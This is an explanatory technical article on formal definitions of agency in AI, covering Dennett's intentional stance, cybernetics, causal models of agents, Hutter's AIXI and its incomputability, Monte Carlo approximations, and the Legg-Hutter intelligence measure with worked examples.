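# Formal definitions of agency for AI: universal reinforcement learning and causal models

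## What a definition of agency has to settle

In artificial intelligence, an agent is, roughly, a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some goal. Researchers in two traditions have tried to define this idea mathematically. Those working on universal reinforcement learning, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter began, assume that an agent is separate from its environment and study how well it could do without knowing that environment in advance. Those working on causal accounts, the best known of which comes from Google DeepMind, start with a model of a whole system, in which some things depend on others, and try to work out which parts of it are decisions.

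*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) builds its working definition from a distinguished entity, perception, action and goals, and describes agent definitions at this level as not particularly controversial. Difficulties arise when such a definition is applied to particular cases.

### A rock, a thermostat and a go program

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident. It works as well as a valve designed for the job, yet hardly anyone would say that it is trying to stop the water.

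A thermostat is harder to classify. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that two descriptions fit it about equally well. One is a reactive rule to start heating if the temperature is below the set point. The other is a goal to keep the temperature close to the set point. The two descriptions are about the same length, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

The third case is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. The network takes in a board position and puts out a move, and it plays at a high level even without searching ahead. In that respect it is as reactive as the thermostat. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly an enormous list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and helps an opponent predict its play. Training adjusted those numbers towards winning, and they no longer change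 once training stops. So, as with any trained program, whatever pursuit of winning there is might belong to the finished program, or to the program together with the process that produced it.

Published definitions still disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places it below the minimum for agenthood because it compares the temperature with a set point but does not appraise whether the difference matters. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) acknowledges that some approaches in AI count thermostats as agents, but reserves the word for systems that deliberate with a model of the world. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) mentions a basic sense in which anything that does anything is an agent. The disagreement over what counts as an agent goes back to at least 1995, when Wooldridge and Jennings complained that the term "agent"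 resists any single accepted definition, as quoted in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025). *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (October 2026) offers a working definition, but cautions that it is a conceptual decomposition and leaves a rigorous model to future research.

Kenton and colleagues want a definition of agency because safety analyses of AI systems often begin with a diagram that marks some part of the system as the agent. The modeller usually assumes this choice is correct. If it isn't, conclusions about what the system has reason to do can be wrong too.

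### Where it ends, what it does, what it is for

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-part definition taken largely from the cognitive scientists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. On this definition, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and steers its behaviour towards that goal. Each part raises a question that a formal definition has to settle, and the example of a thermostat shows why none of the answers is obvious.

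A thermostat could be just the box on the wall, in which case its action is to close a switch, or the box together with the heater, in which case its action is to put heat into the room. The choice of boundary therefore partly determines what the actions are, but it doesn't settle the question, because not everything that happens at a boundary is an action. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it, where the energy and the initiative come from outside the wall.

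Goals are harder to identify, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that brings every room to 20°C regardless of its setting fits the goal "make it 20°C" perfectly. If every outcome is worth exactly zero, nothing a system does can be a mistake. Abel and colleagues take this point from research on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a system's goal from its behaviour. Since behaviour alone never singles out one goal, a definition of agency needs some extra principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

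Whether a system has the fourth part, steering, depends on what counts as a change. A working thermostat appears to adapt if giving different outputs at different temperatures counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts, because it follows the same rule for its whole life. Abel and colleagues conclude that every such judgment is relative to choices the observer makes beforehand, which they call a reference frame.

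A definition also has to settle whether agency comes in degrees. Under the four-part definition, a system is an agent if it meets all the conditions and otherwise is not. Orseau and colleagues instead use a record of the system's inputs and outputs to compute the probability an observer should assign to its being an agent. A probability of one half may mean only that the observer has not seen enough, rather than that the system is half an agent, so measuring degrees of agency requires a different quantity.

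### Stances and feedback

Philosophers and engineers had informal definitions of agency long before there were formal ones. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to its physical state. From the design stance, we assume that its parts will do what their designer meant them to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having information and goals, and work out the most rational thing for it to do. His example was a chess computer too complex for even its designers to predict by following the program, so a human opponent does best to predict its moves by asking which ones are good. For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it, and the decision to treat it as one is pragmatic. Even a thermostat can therefore qualify, since we can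 say that it "perceives" the cold and "wants" warmth. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied with a "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many different ways in response to many different cues, and attributing a goal to it gives a single explanation for behaviours that a mechanical account would explain separately. This condition counts against a thermostat with one sensor and one switch, because it has little variety of behaviour for a goal to explain.

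The other older source is cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, a definition they admitted was vague. It includes a target-seeking torpedo but excludes a clock, whose movement heads for no particular end state, and a gun, which can be fired at random. They thought purposeful behaviour depended on negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal corrects the motion. By that criterion, the thermostat is purposeful and the rock is not. They deliberately left causality out of their account. On the question of the boundary, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby later said, in a remark collected by the Cybernetics Society, that a system is a set of variables that stay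 isolated for long enough to discuss, so here too someone has to pick the variables.

Both ideas depend on an interpreter. The mathematical traditions are attempts to replace the interpreter with something one can calculate or test, and they start from different assumptions.

### Starting from an interface

Universal reinforcement learning settles the boundary and the actions by stipulation. In the version that Shane Legg and Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), agent and environment take turns sending each other symbols. The environment sends a percept, which has two parts: an observation, and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the current situation is. The agent answers with an action from a finite list. This division is the agent-environment interface. The sequence of everything exchanged so far is the history:

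$$o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 o_3 r_3 a_3 \ldots$$

A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for any history. The environment, $\mu$, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will come up heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. The guess is the action, and the percept is the number of heads together with a reward of 1 or 0. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the policy "always guess 1" earns an average of 0.5 a round, against 0.25 for always guessing 0 or always guessing 2. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%, so a player who keeps count will learn to guess 2. Such a policy needs the results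 of all past rounds, which is why the definition lets a policy depend on the entire history.

Comparing policies also requires a rule for adding up reward over time. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly learns to get a reward of 0.9 in every round, and another that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds while it explores and then gets 1.0 in every round. The first is ahead after 100 rounds, with about 90 to the second's 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead, with 936 to about 900. A common rule uses a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward $i$ steps in the future by $\gamma^i$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as about 0.42. The value of a policy in an environment is then its expected total discounted reward.

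The framework also stipulates the agent's goal, which is to get reward, and the environment determines what earns it. It places no conditions on what happens inside the agent. Legg and Hutter allow $\pi$ to be a program that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$ whatever it receives, or a human pushing buttons. A rock could also count, as a policy that sends the same symbol forever. Work in this tradition therefore measures how good an agent something is, with little need to decide whether it is an agent at all, and this measurement makes sense only once someone has specified the interface between agent and environment.

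### Starting from causes

Causal accounts use a different vocabulary. A structural causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from its direct causes and some random noise. Its causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes. An intervention, written $\text{do}(X = x)$, replaces the rule for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other rules alone. A soft intervention replaces the rule for $X$ with some other rule. Interventions also show where the arrows belong. As Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, an experimenter can change one variable, hold everything else fixed, and see whether a second variable responds.

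A thermostat illustrates the difference between intervening on a variable and observing it. In an imaginary town where half the nights are cold and half are mild, the thermostat runs the heater on most of the cold nights and few of the mild ones. The last two columns give the probabilities that the room is warm by morning.

| Night | Share of nights | Chance that the heater runs | Room warm if heater runs | Room warm if heater is off |
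|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Someone who merely keeps a log will find that 90% of the nights with the heater running were cold, and 90% of the nights with it off were mild. So

$$P(\text{warm} \mid \text{heater on}) = 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.64$$

$$P(\text{warm} \mid \text{heater off}) = 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.74$$

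Going by the log, the heater seems to make the room colder. Now let someone override the thermostat and force the heater on, or off, whatever the weather. Half of the nights in each group are cold, as in the town at large:

$$P(\text{warm} \mid \text{do}(\text{heater on})) = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.80$$

$$P(\text{warm} \mid \text{do}(\text{heater off})) = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.50$$

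The heater raises the chance of a warm room by 30 percentage points. The log was misleading because the thermostat responds to the weather, which makes a running heater evidence of a cold night. The intervention cuts the arrow from weather to heater, so a running heater is no longer evidence of a cold night. Anything that chooses its actions to suit the circumstances can distort a record of its behaviour in this way, so an account of agency based on what actions cause cannot rely on passive records alone.

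A causal influence diagram is a graph that describes a decision problem by sorting its variables into decisions, chance events and utilities. A utility is what the decision-maker is trying to increase. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The choice of direction is the decision, the mouse's final position is a chance variable, and finding the cheese gives a utility of 1. Choosing right succeeds with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and choosing left with probability 0.30.

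In a diagram like this, the modeller labels the mouse's direction a decision without testing whether it is one. Kenton and colleagues propose justifying the label by experiment. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

### The uses of a definition

The two starting points suit different tasks. If the interface is given, researchers can specify an ideal agent, as Hutter did with AIXI, and score other agents by the reward they would collect across many environments. Both tasks treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on. Real agents are physical parts of that world, so a further task is to define an ideal agent that is part of it too. Researchers can use causal experiments to detect which parts of a given system are agents, but the results depend on the variables and boundary they chose. Once they have identified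 an agent, they can measure how strongly it pursues a goal, predict which features of its surroundings it has reason to influence, and infer from its competence what it must know about the world. The most ambitious task is to derive agents from a system's behaviour or dynamics without assuming that it contains any.

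## Specifying the ideal agent: AIXI

Given an interface, a natural ideal is the policy that collects the most reward. An agent that knows the rules of its environment can calculate this policy if it has enough time, but a general-purpose agent doesn't know the rules in advance. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proposed that such an agent should average over every environment a computer program could generate, with more weight on simpler ones, and then plan as if that average were the real environment. The resulting agent is called AIXI, which combines "AI" with the Greek letter $\xi$ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the average.

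### Planning when the rules are known

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment $\mu$ and wants as much total reward as possible up to some last round $m$. It can work backwards. For every history that could lead to the last round, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. It then does the same for the round before, counting what it can expect to earn afterwards, and so on back to the present. The best achievable value after a history $h$ is

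$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid ha)\,\bigl[r + V(hae)\bigr]$$

Here $a$ ranges over the possible actions, $e$ ranges over the percepts that might follow, and $r$ is the reward contained in $e$. The history extended by that action and percept is $hae$, and $V$ is zero after round $m$. Because the agent controls only its actions, the calculation alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts, a method known as expectimax.

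Hutter says this part is ordinary sequential decision theory and contains nothing new. He insists that the agent look ahead, because one that maximised only the next reward would play very badly in a series of chess games where only wins are rewarded. He also uses whole histories instead of the recurring states used in most reinforcement learning, to avoid assuming that any situation comes up twice.

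### Solomonoff's prior

To handle an unknown environment, Hutter borrowed a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, a simple model of a computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin tosses. A particular program $\ell$ bits long turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string $x$ is the chance that the machine's output starts with $x$:

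$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, each cut off at the last bit needed to produce $x$. A million zeros have a fairly high prior probability because a very short program prints them. A typical record of a million coin tosses needs a program about a million bits long, so its probability is tiny. The length of the shortest program for an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, and the shortest programs dominate the sum. Program lengths depend on the reference machine $U$, and a bad choice of $U$ can seriously harm the agent's performance.

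Solomonoff showed that if the data come from any computable probability distribution $\mu$, the squared differences between this prior's forecasts and the correct ones have a finite expected total, even over an infinite sequence. The expected squared difference must therefore approach zero. Hutter bounds the total by $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, up to an additive constant, which is about 35 for a source with a complexity of 100 bits. The total is finite because $M$ assigns every string at least about $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ assigns it. If $M$'s forecasts stayed worse than $\mu$'s, the ratio of the two probabilities would keep shrinking and eventually fall below that minimum.

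### Environments that may stop

AIXI needs a version of this prior in which the programs also read the agent's actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines AIXI's hypotheses as all "lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures". "Conditional" means that an environment assigns probabilities to percepts given the agent's actions, and "chronological" means that a percept can't depend on later actions.

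A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program can produce rising estimates that converge on it, even if the program never establishes how close they are. An example is the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually halts. A program can estimate this by running all programs in parallel and adding the probability of each one that halts. The total only goes up, but there is no general way to tell whether the programs still running will halt.

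A semimeasure is like a probability distribution, except that the probabilities of the next percepts may add up to less than one. This happens because a program can print some percepts and then halt, or run forever without printing another. If programs that print 0 next have half of the remaining weight, programs that print 1 have a quarter, and the rest never print anything more, the probabilities add up to three quarters. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the missing probability as the probability that the string has only finite length. Leike and Hutter informally interpret it as the probability that the environment ends.

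Admitting these defective distributions has a practical advantage. Hutter shows that a program can list every member of the enlarged class. No program can list exactly the computable distributions that do add up to one, since that would require knowing which programs eventually fall silent. The universal mixture is the weighted sum over the class:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

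The term $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the first $t$ percepts in response to the first $t$ actions. The mixture is itself in the class, so an agent can plan with it as with any single environment. AIXI assumes that the true environment is in the class, which Leike and Hutter consider a rather weak assumption because the class is so large.

### The formula

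AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive. It multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the latest percept, then divides by the sum of these products over all environments. A deterministic environment gives each percept a probability of one or zero, so its weight falls to zero the first time it predicts a percept incorrectly. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as learning by eliminating programs that are inconsistent with the history.

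Planning with the mixture gives AIXI's action in round $t$. In this version the agent moves first in each round, and the percept follows:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,[\,r_t + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

AIXI learns through the innermost sum, which runs over the programs $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, make the reference machine $U$ print exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Because the past actions and percepts are fixed, programs that would have produced different past percepts contribute nothing. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present round to the last round $m$, with each $r_i$ read off from the percept $e_i$. The alternating maxima and sums are the expectimax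 calculation, and "arg max" gives the maximizing action.

This formula uses only deterministic programs, while the universal mixture also contains environments that behave randomly. Hutter shows that the two ways of assigning weights agree up to a constant factor, because one can treat a random environment as a probability distribution over deterministic ones. The formula also omits the division in Bayes' rule. The divisor is the same for every action, so it can't affect which one the agent chooses.

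### Two environments and one disappointment

The full mixture contains infinitely many environments, but two are enough to show how the formula works. In environment L, pressing the left button always gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives 0. In environment R, the rewards are reversed. Suppose L has complexity 2 and R has complexity 4. Their weights are $2^{-2} = 1/4$ and $2^{-4} = 1/16$. Dividing each weight by the total, $5/16$, gives probabilities of 0.8 for L and 0.2 for R.

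With two rounds to play, pressing left first earns 2 if L is the true environment. If R is true, the first round pays nothing, but the agent then knows what to do and earns 1 in the second. The calculation for pressing right is similar:

$$\text{left first: } 0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8 \qquad \text{right first: } 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$$

The agent therefore presses left. Suppose the reward is 0. L assigned that percept a probability of 0, so its weight becomes $1/4 \times 0 = 0$. R assigned it a probability of 1, so its weight stays at $1/16$, which is now the total weight. The probability of R rises from 0.2 to 1, and the agent presses right from then on.

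### What AIXI maximises

AIXI's target is the highest expected reward under the mixture. If $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, AIXI is a policy that maximises

$$\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi$$

AIXI maximizes expected reward across environments, but no single policy can get the highest reward in each one. Hutter's example is a choice between heaven and hell, in which the first action settles every later reward. Suppose that in L, pressing left at the start gives a reward of 1 in every round, while pressing right gives 0 in every round, and that R is the reverse. With the same weights as before, AIXI presses left, as its definition requires, and expects $0.8m$ over $m$ rounds. If the true environment is R, it gets nothing, although a policy made for R would have received $m$.

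Even when mistakes are reversible, an agent can make far more of them than a predictor. Suppose only one of 1,024 identical-looking buttons gives a reward. Specifying the right button takes 10 bits, but an agent that has to find it by trial and error may press 1,023 wrong ones first, because each failure rules out only one button. When Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic binary sequence, each error at least halves the total weight of the remaining hypotheses, so a sequence with 10 bits of complexity allows only about ten errors.

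The guarantee that forecasts converge carries over to AIXI's universal mixture, but only for the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes. Hutter points out that choosing well also requires accurate forecasts for the actions it doesn't take, which the guarantee doesn't cover. His paper argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but presents its universal optimality as something he expects to be true.

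### The horizon

AIXI has no separate drive to explore and gathers information only when doing so raises expected reward, which depends on how many rounds remain. Suppose the heaven-and-hell example had a third button that gives no reward but reveals whether the environment is L or R. Pressing it first takes one round and guarantees a reward in all the others, for a total of $m-1$. Pressing left straight away gives an expected total of $0.8m$. Pressing left is therefore better with three rounds to play (2.4 against 2), while pressing the third button first is better with ten (9 against 8).

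Hutter calls the horizon $m$ the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. If the agent's lifetime is known, $m$ can be its last round. Discounting future rewards removes the need for a last round, but an exponential discount introduces an arbitrary timescale. A discount that falls as a power of the round number makes the agent look further ahead as it gets older. Hutter finds this appealing and remarks that people of age $k$ usually don't plan for more than about the next $k$ years, but he is uneasy about limiting the agent's foresight from the start.

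Letting $m$ go to infinity without a discount can leave an agent with no reward, even if it knows the environment perfectly. Hutter describes an environment in which idling for $k$ consecutive unrewarded rounds lets the agent collect rewards for $k^2$ consecutive rounds. An agent with 110 rounds does best to idle for 10 and collect for 100. An agent with no last round can always do better by idling longer, so it idles forever. Leike and Hutter avoid the problem by requiring the discount factors for all future rounds to have a finite sum.

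### How incomputable it is

No program can compute AIXI's policy. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If such a program existed, it could be built into an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows the program, and reward 1 in every round after the first deviation. This environment would be computable, so the mixture would give it some positive weight $w$. AIXI would follow its own policy there and receive no reward, until the value it assigned to continuing fell below $w$. But deviating would be worth at least $w$, since it would bring reward 1 in every later round if this environment were the true one. AIXI maximises expected reward, so it would have to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

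Some incomputable functions are harder to approximate than others. A function is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Mathematicians rank harder problems in levels above this one, according to how much help a computer would need from an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable to guide practical work, because ordinary computers can't approximate anything at a higher level. Their paper *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) applies the same kind of ranking to Solomonoff's prior.

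One of the two features that raise AIXI's level of incomputability is that actions can tie. If two actions have exactly the same value, improving the estimates of both will never prove that they are equal. This problem disappears if the agent may take any action whose value is within some small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. The margin can shrink towards zero over time, so the agent loses little value.

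In Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the definition of AIXI for an infinite horizon counts only rewards in histories that go on forever, which can lead to bad choices in environments that may end. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the 2005 definition, the agent chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, even if the environment then ends, so the agent chooses the first.

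| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| Infinite horizon, 2005 definition | At most two levels above | At most one level above |
| Infinite horizon, revised definition | At most one level above | Limit computable |

The exact versions are incomputable on every reference machine. The paper's abstract also states that AIXI is not limit computable, whereas *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* had described it as "only limit-computable". The paper proves this stronger claim only for the 2005 definition, and only on a reference machine built for the purpose, where even some near-optimal policies are not limit computable. For the other two versions, the lower bounds rule out computability but leave open whether the exact policy is limit computable.

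The main difficulty in computing AIXI comes from weighing programs that may or may not print anything more, rather than from planning. Leike and Hutter show that a near-optimal policy is fully computable if the agent knows its environment, the environment is certain to continue, and the discount is computable.

### Approximations

Hutter's first paper already contained a computable substitute, AIXI*tl*. In each round it runs every program up to $l$ bits long for at most $t$ steps, and follows the one with the highest provable lower bound on its own future reward. This takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per round. Even at $l = 100$, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$, so the construction is of theoretical interest only.

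*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gave the first practical approximation. It replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction suffix trees, which forecast the next bit by looking up the most recent bits of the history. An algorithm called context tree weighting quickly computes the exact average over all such trees up to a fixed depth, giving smaller trees more weight. The paper also replaced the full expectimax calculation, whose computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds ahead, with Monte Carlo tree search. This method simulates random futures from the learnt model and spends more simulations on actions that have done well so far.

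In Tiger, one of their test problems, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and finding the gold gives 10. Listening gives −1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one listen, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. If a second listen agrees with the first, the probability of being right rises to about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the door rises to about 6.7. The agent isn't told any of this and has to learn the rules from its percepts.

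Veness and colleagues also tested a simpler planner that used the same learnt model but only averaged the rewards from random futures for each immediate action, without building a search tree. The scores below are average rewards per round, and the times are for the version with tree search.

| Task | Rounds of experience | Seconds per decision | Score with tree search | Score with simpler planner |
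|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

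Veness and colleagues describe these results as optimal or close to it. In three-card Kuhn poker, the best possible average against the opponent they used is 1/18, or about 0.06. The agent also matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison the researchers could make. Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent starts seated, learns from listening only while seated, and must stand before opening a door. On most of the other tasks, a good model of the environment mattered more than deep planning.

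The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ underlying states, in which the agent could perceive only its immediate surroundings. It learnt to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

These experiments test how AIXI learns more than how it explores. The agent looked only 2 to 12 rounds ahead, too few for the value of information to show up reliably, so Veness and colleagues made it act at random much of the time while it learnt. They then turned off the random actions to measure its score. They also thought it unrealistic to expect the method to handle real images or sound, because suffix trees of limited depth can't represent such data well.

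Veness and colleagues saw AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour, comparable to the minimax principle in decision theory, that could guide the design of practical algorithms. It still serves as a theoretical reference point. The report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Hutter and Legg, places "Universal AI" at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence.

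## Scoring an agent and judging what counts as optimal

The quantity that AIXI maximises can also serve as a yardstick for other agents. Legg and Hutter proposed this use in *Universal Intelligence*. They started from an informal definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned each part of it into mathematics. The result is the Legg-Hutter score:

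$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. To score highly, an agent has to collect a lot of reward in most simple environments and a fair amount in many complex ones.

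### Why rewards have a cap and simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter cap each environment's total reward at 1 instead of using a discount factor, and they let the environment spread that reward over time in any way. A discount factor $\gamma$ fixes how far ahead an agent has reason to look, which is about 20 rounds when $\gamma = 0.95$. For any such limit, some tasks need more foresight. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure rather than a separate version for every value of $\gamma$.

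Some critics objected that the real universe has no such limit on reward. Legg and Hutter replied that the universe itself doesn't provide rewards. Something has to interpret its state as good or bad, and the limit could come from that interpreter.

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments can't all have equal shares. Legg and Hutter based them on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is best. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an agent that expects simple patterns does better on average.

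An intelligent agent can still lose in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to \$10 notes one at a time, asks "Yes or no?", and hands over the note after each "yes". By the 13th note, an intelligent player says "yes" without hesitation, and the questioner shoots him, as he had planned from the start. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have survived.

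An environment can be complex in this sense without being difficult. If its rules are intricate but it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, every policy is optimal in it.

Legg and Hutter compared several simple agents by argument because $K$ is incomputable, so the scores can't be calculated exactly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it excels in one environment of small weight and fails almost everywhere else. An agent that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, since almost every environment has some regularity of that kind. This agent does badly on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward and climbing earns none, but sliding down in the next round earns 16 times as much as resting. An agent that looks two rounds ahead will climb to get the larger reward.

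If the score and AIXI use the same environments, weights and rule for adding up rewards, AIXI gets the highest score by construction, because it is defined to maximise that score. Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

### A ranking that reverses

Program lengths depend on the reference machine, and a small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are only two environments, and in both a lamp shows red or green and the agent presses a red or a green button. "Match" rewards pressing the colour shown, and "Oppose" rewards pressing the other one. A correct press in round $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k}$, so a perfect record totals 1.

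A copycat always presses the colour shown, which earns 1 in Match and 0 in Oppose. A contrarian always presses the other colour, so its scores are reversed. A learner copies in the first round, then switches if that earned no reward. It earns 1 in Match and 0.5 in Oppose, where it misses only the first reward.

If the shortest program for Match is 3 bits long and the shortest for Oppose is 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. On another machine, the lengths could be swapped.

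| Agent | Score with Match 3 bits, Oppose 5 bits | Score with Match 5 bits, Oppose 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Contrarian | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| Learner | 0.141 | 0.094 |

The copycat and the contrarian swap ranks between the two machines. The learner is the best possible agent on the first machine, but on the second it scores lower than the contrarian, which learns nothing. The best agent on the second machine is a learner that starts by acting like the contrarian.

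Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first reads an interpreter, so changing machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of that interpreter. In prediction, the interpreter adds only a fixed number of errors to the bound, however long the sequence. But Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that no such theorem is known for AIXI, and argue that there can't be one. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing machines can change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple.

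### Other standards of optimality

If the highest score depends on the machine, some other standard might not. Researchers in this tradition have considered several.

| Standard | What a policy has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | No other policy has a higher Legg-Hutter score |
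| Self-optimisation | As the horizon grows, its value approaches the best achievable in every environment |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | As time passes, the gap between its value and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average of that gap over all rounds so far shrinks to zero |

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the result doesn't distinguish AIXI even from a policy that always takes the same action. Suppose policy B does better than policy A in some environment. Then there is a history after which they act differently for the first time. Now take an environment that plays out that history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. A does better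 than B there, so B doesn't dominate A. This environment is computable even if A isn't, since its program only has to store one history and one action.

Self-optimisation is too strong a requirement for the class of all computable environments. The heaven-and-hell environments of the previous section are both computable, and no policy can do well in both. Hutter's theorem about self-optimising agents applies only to classes of environments that exclude such pairs.

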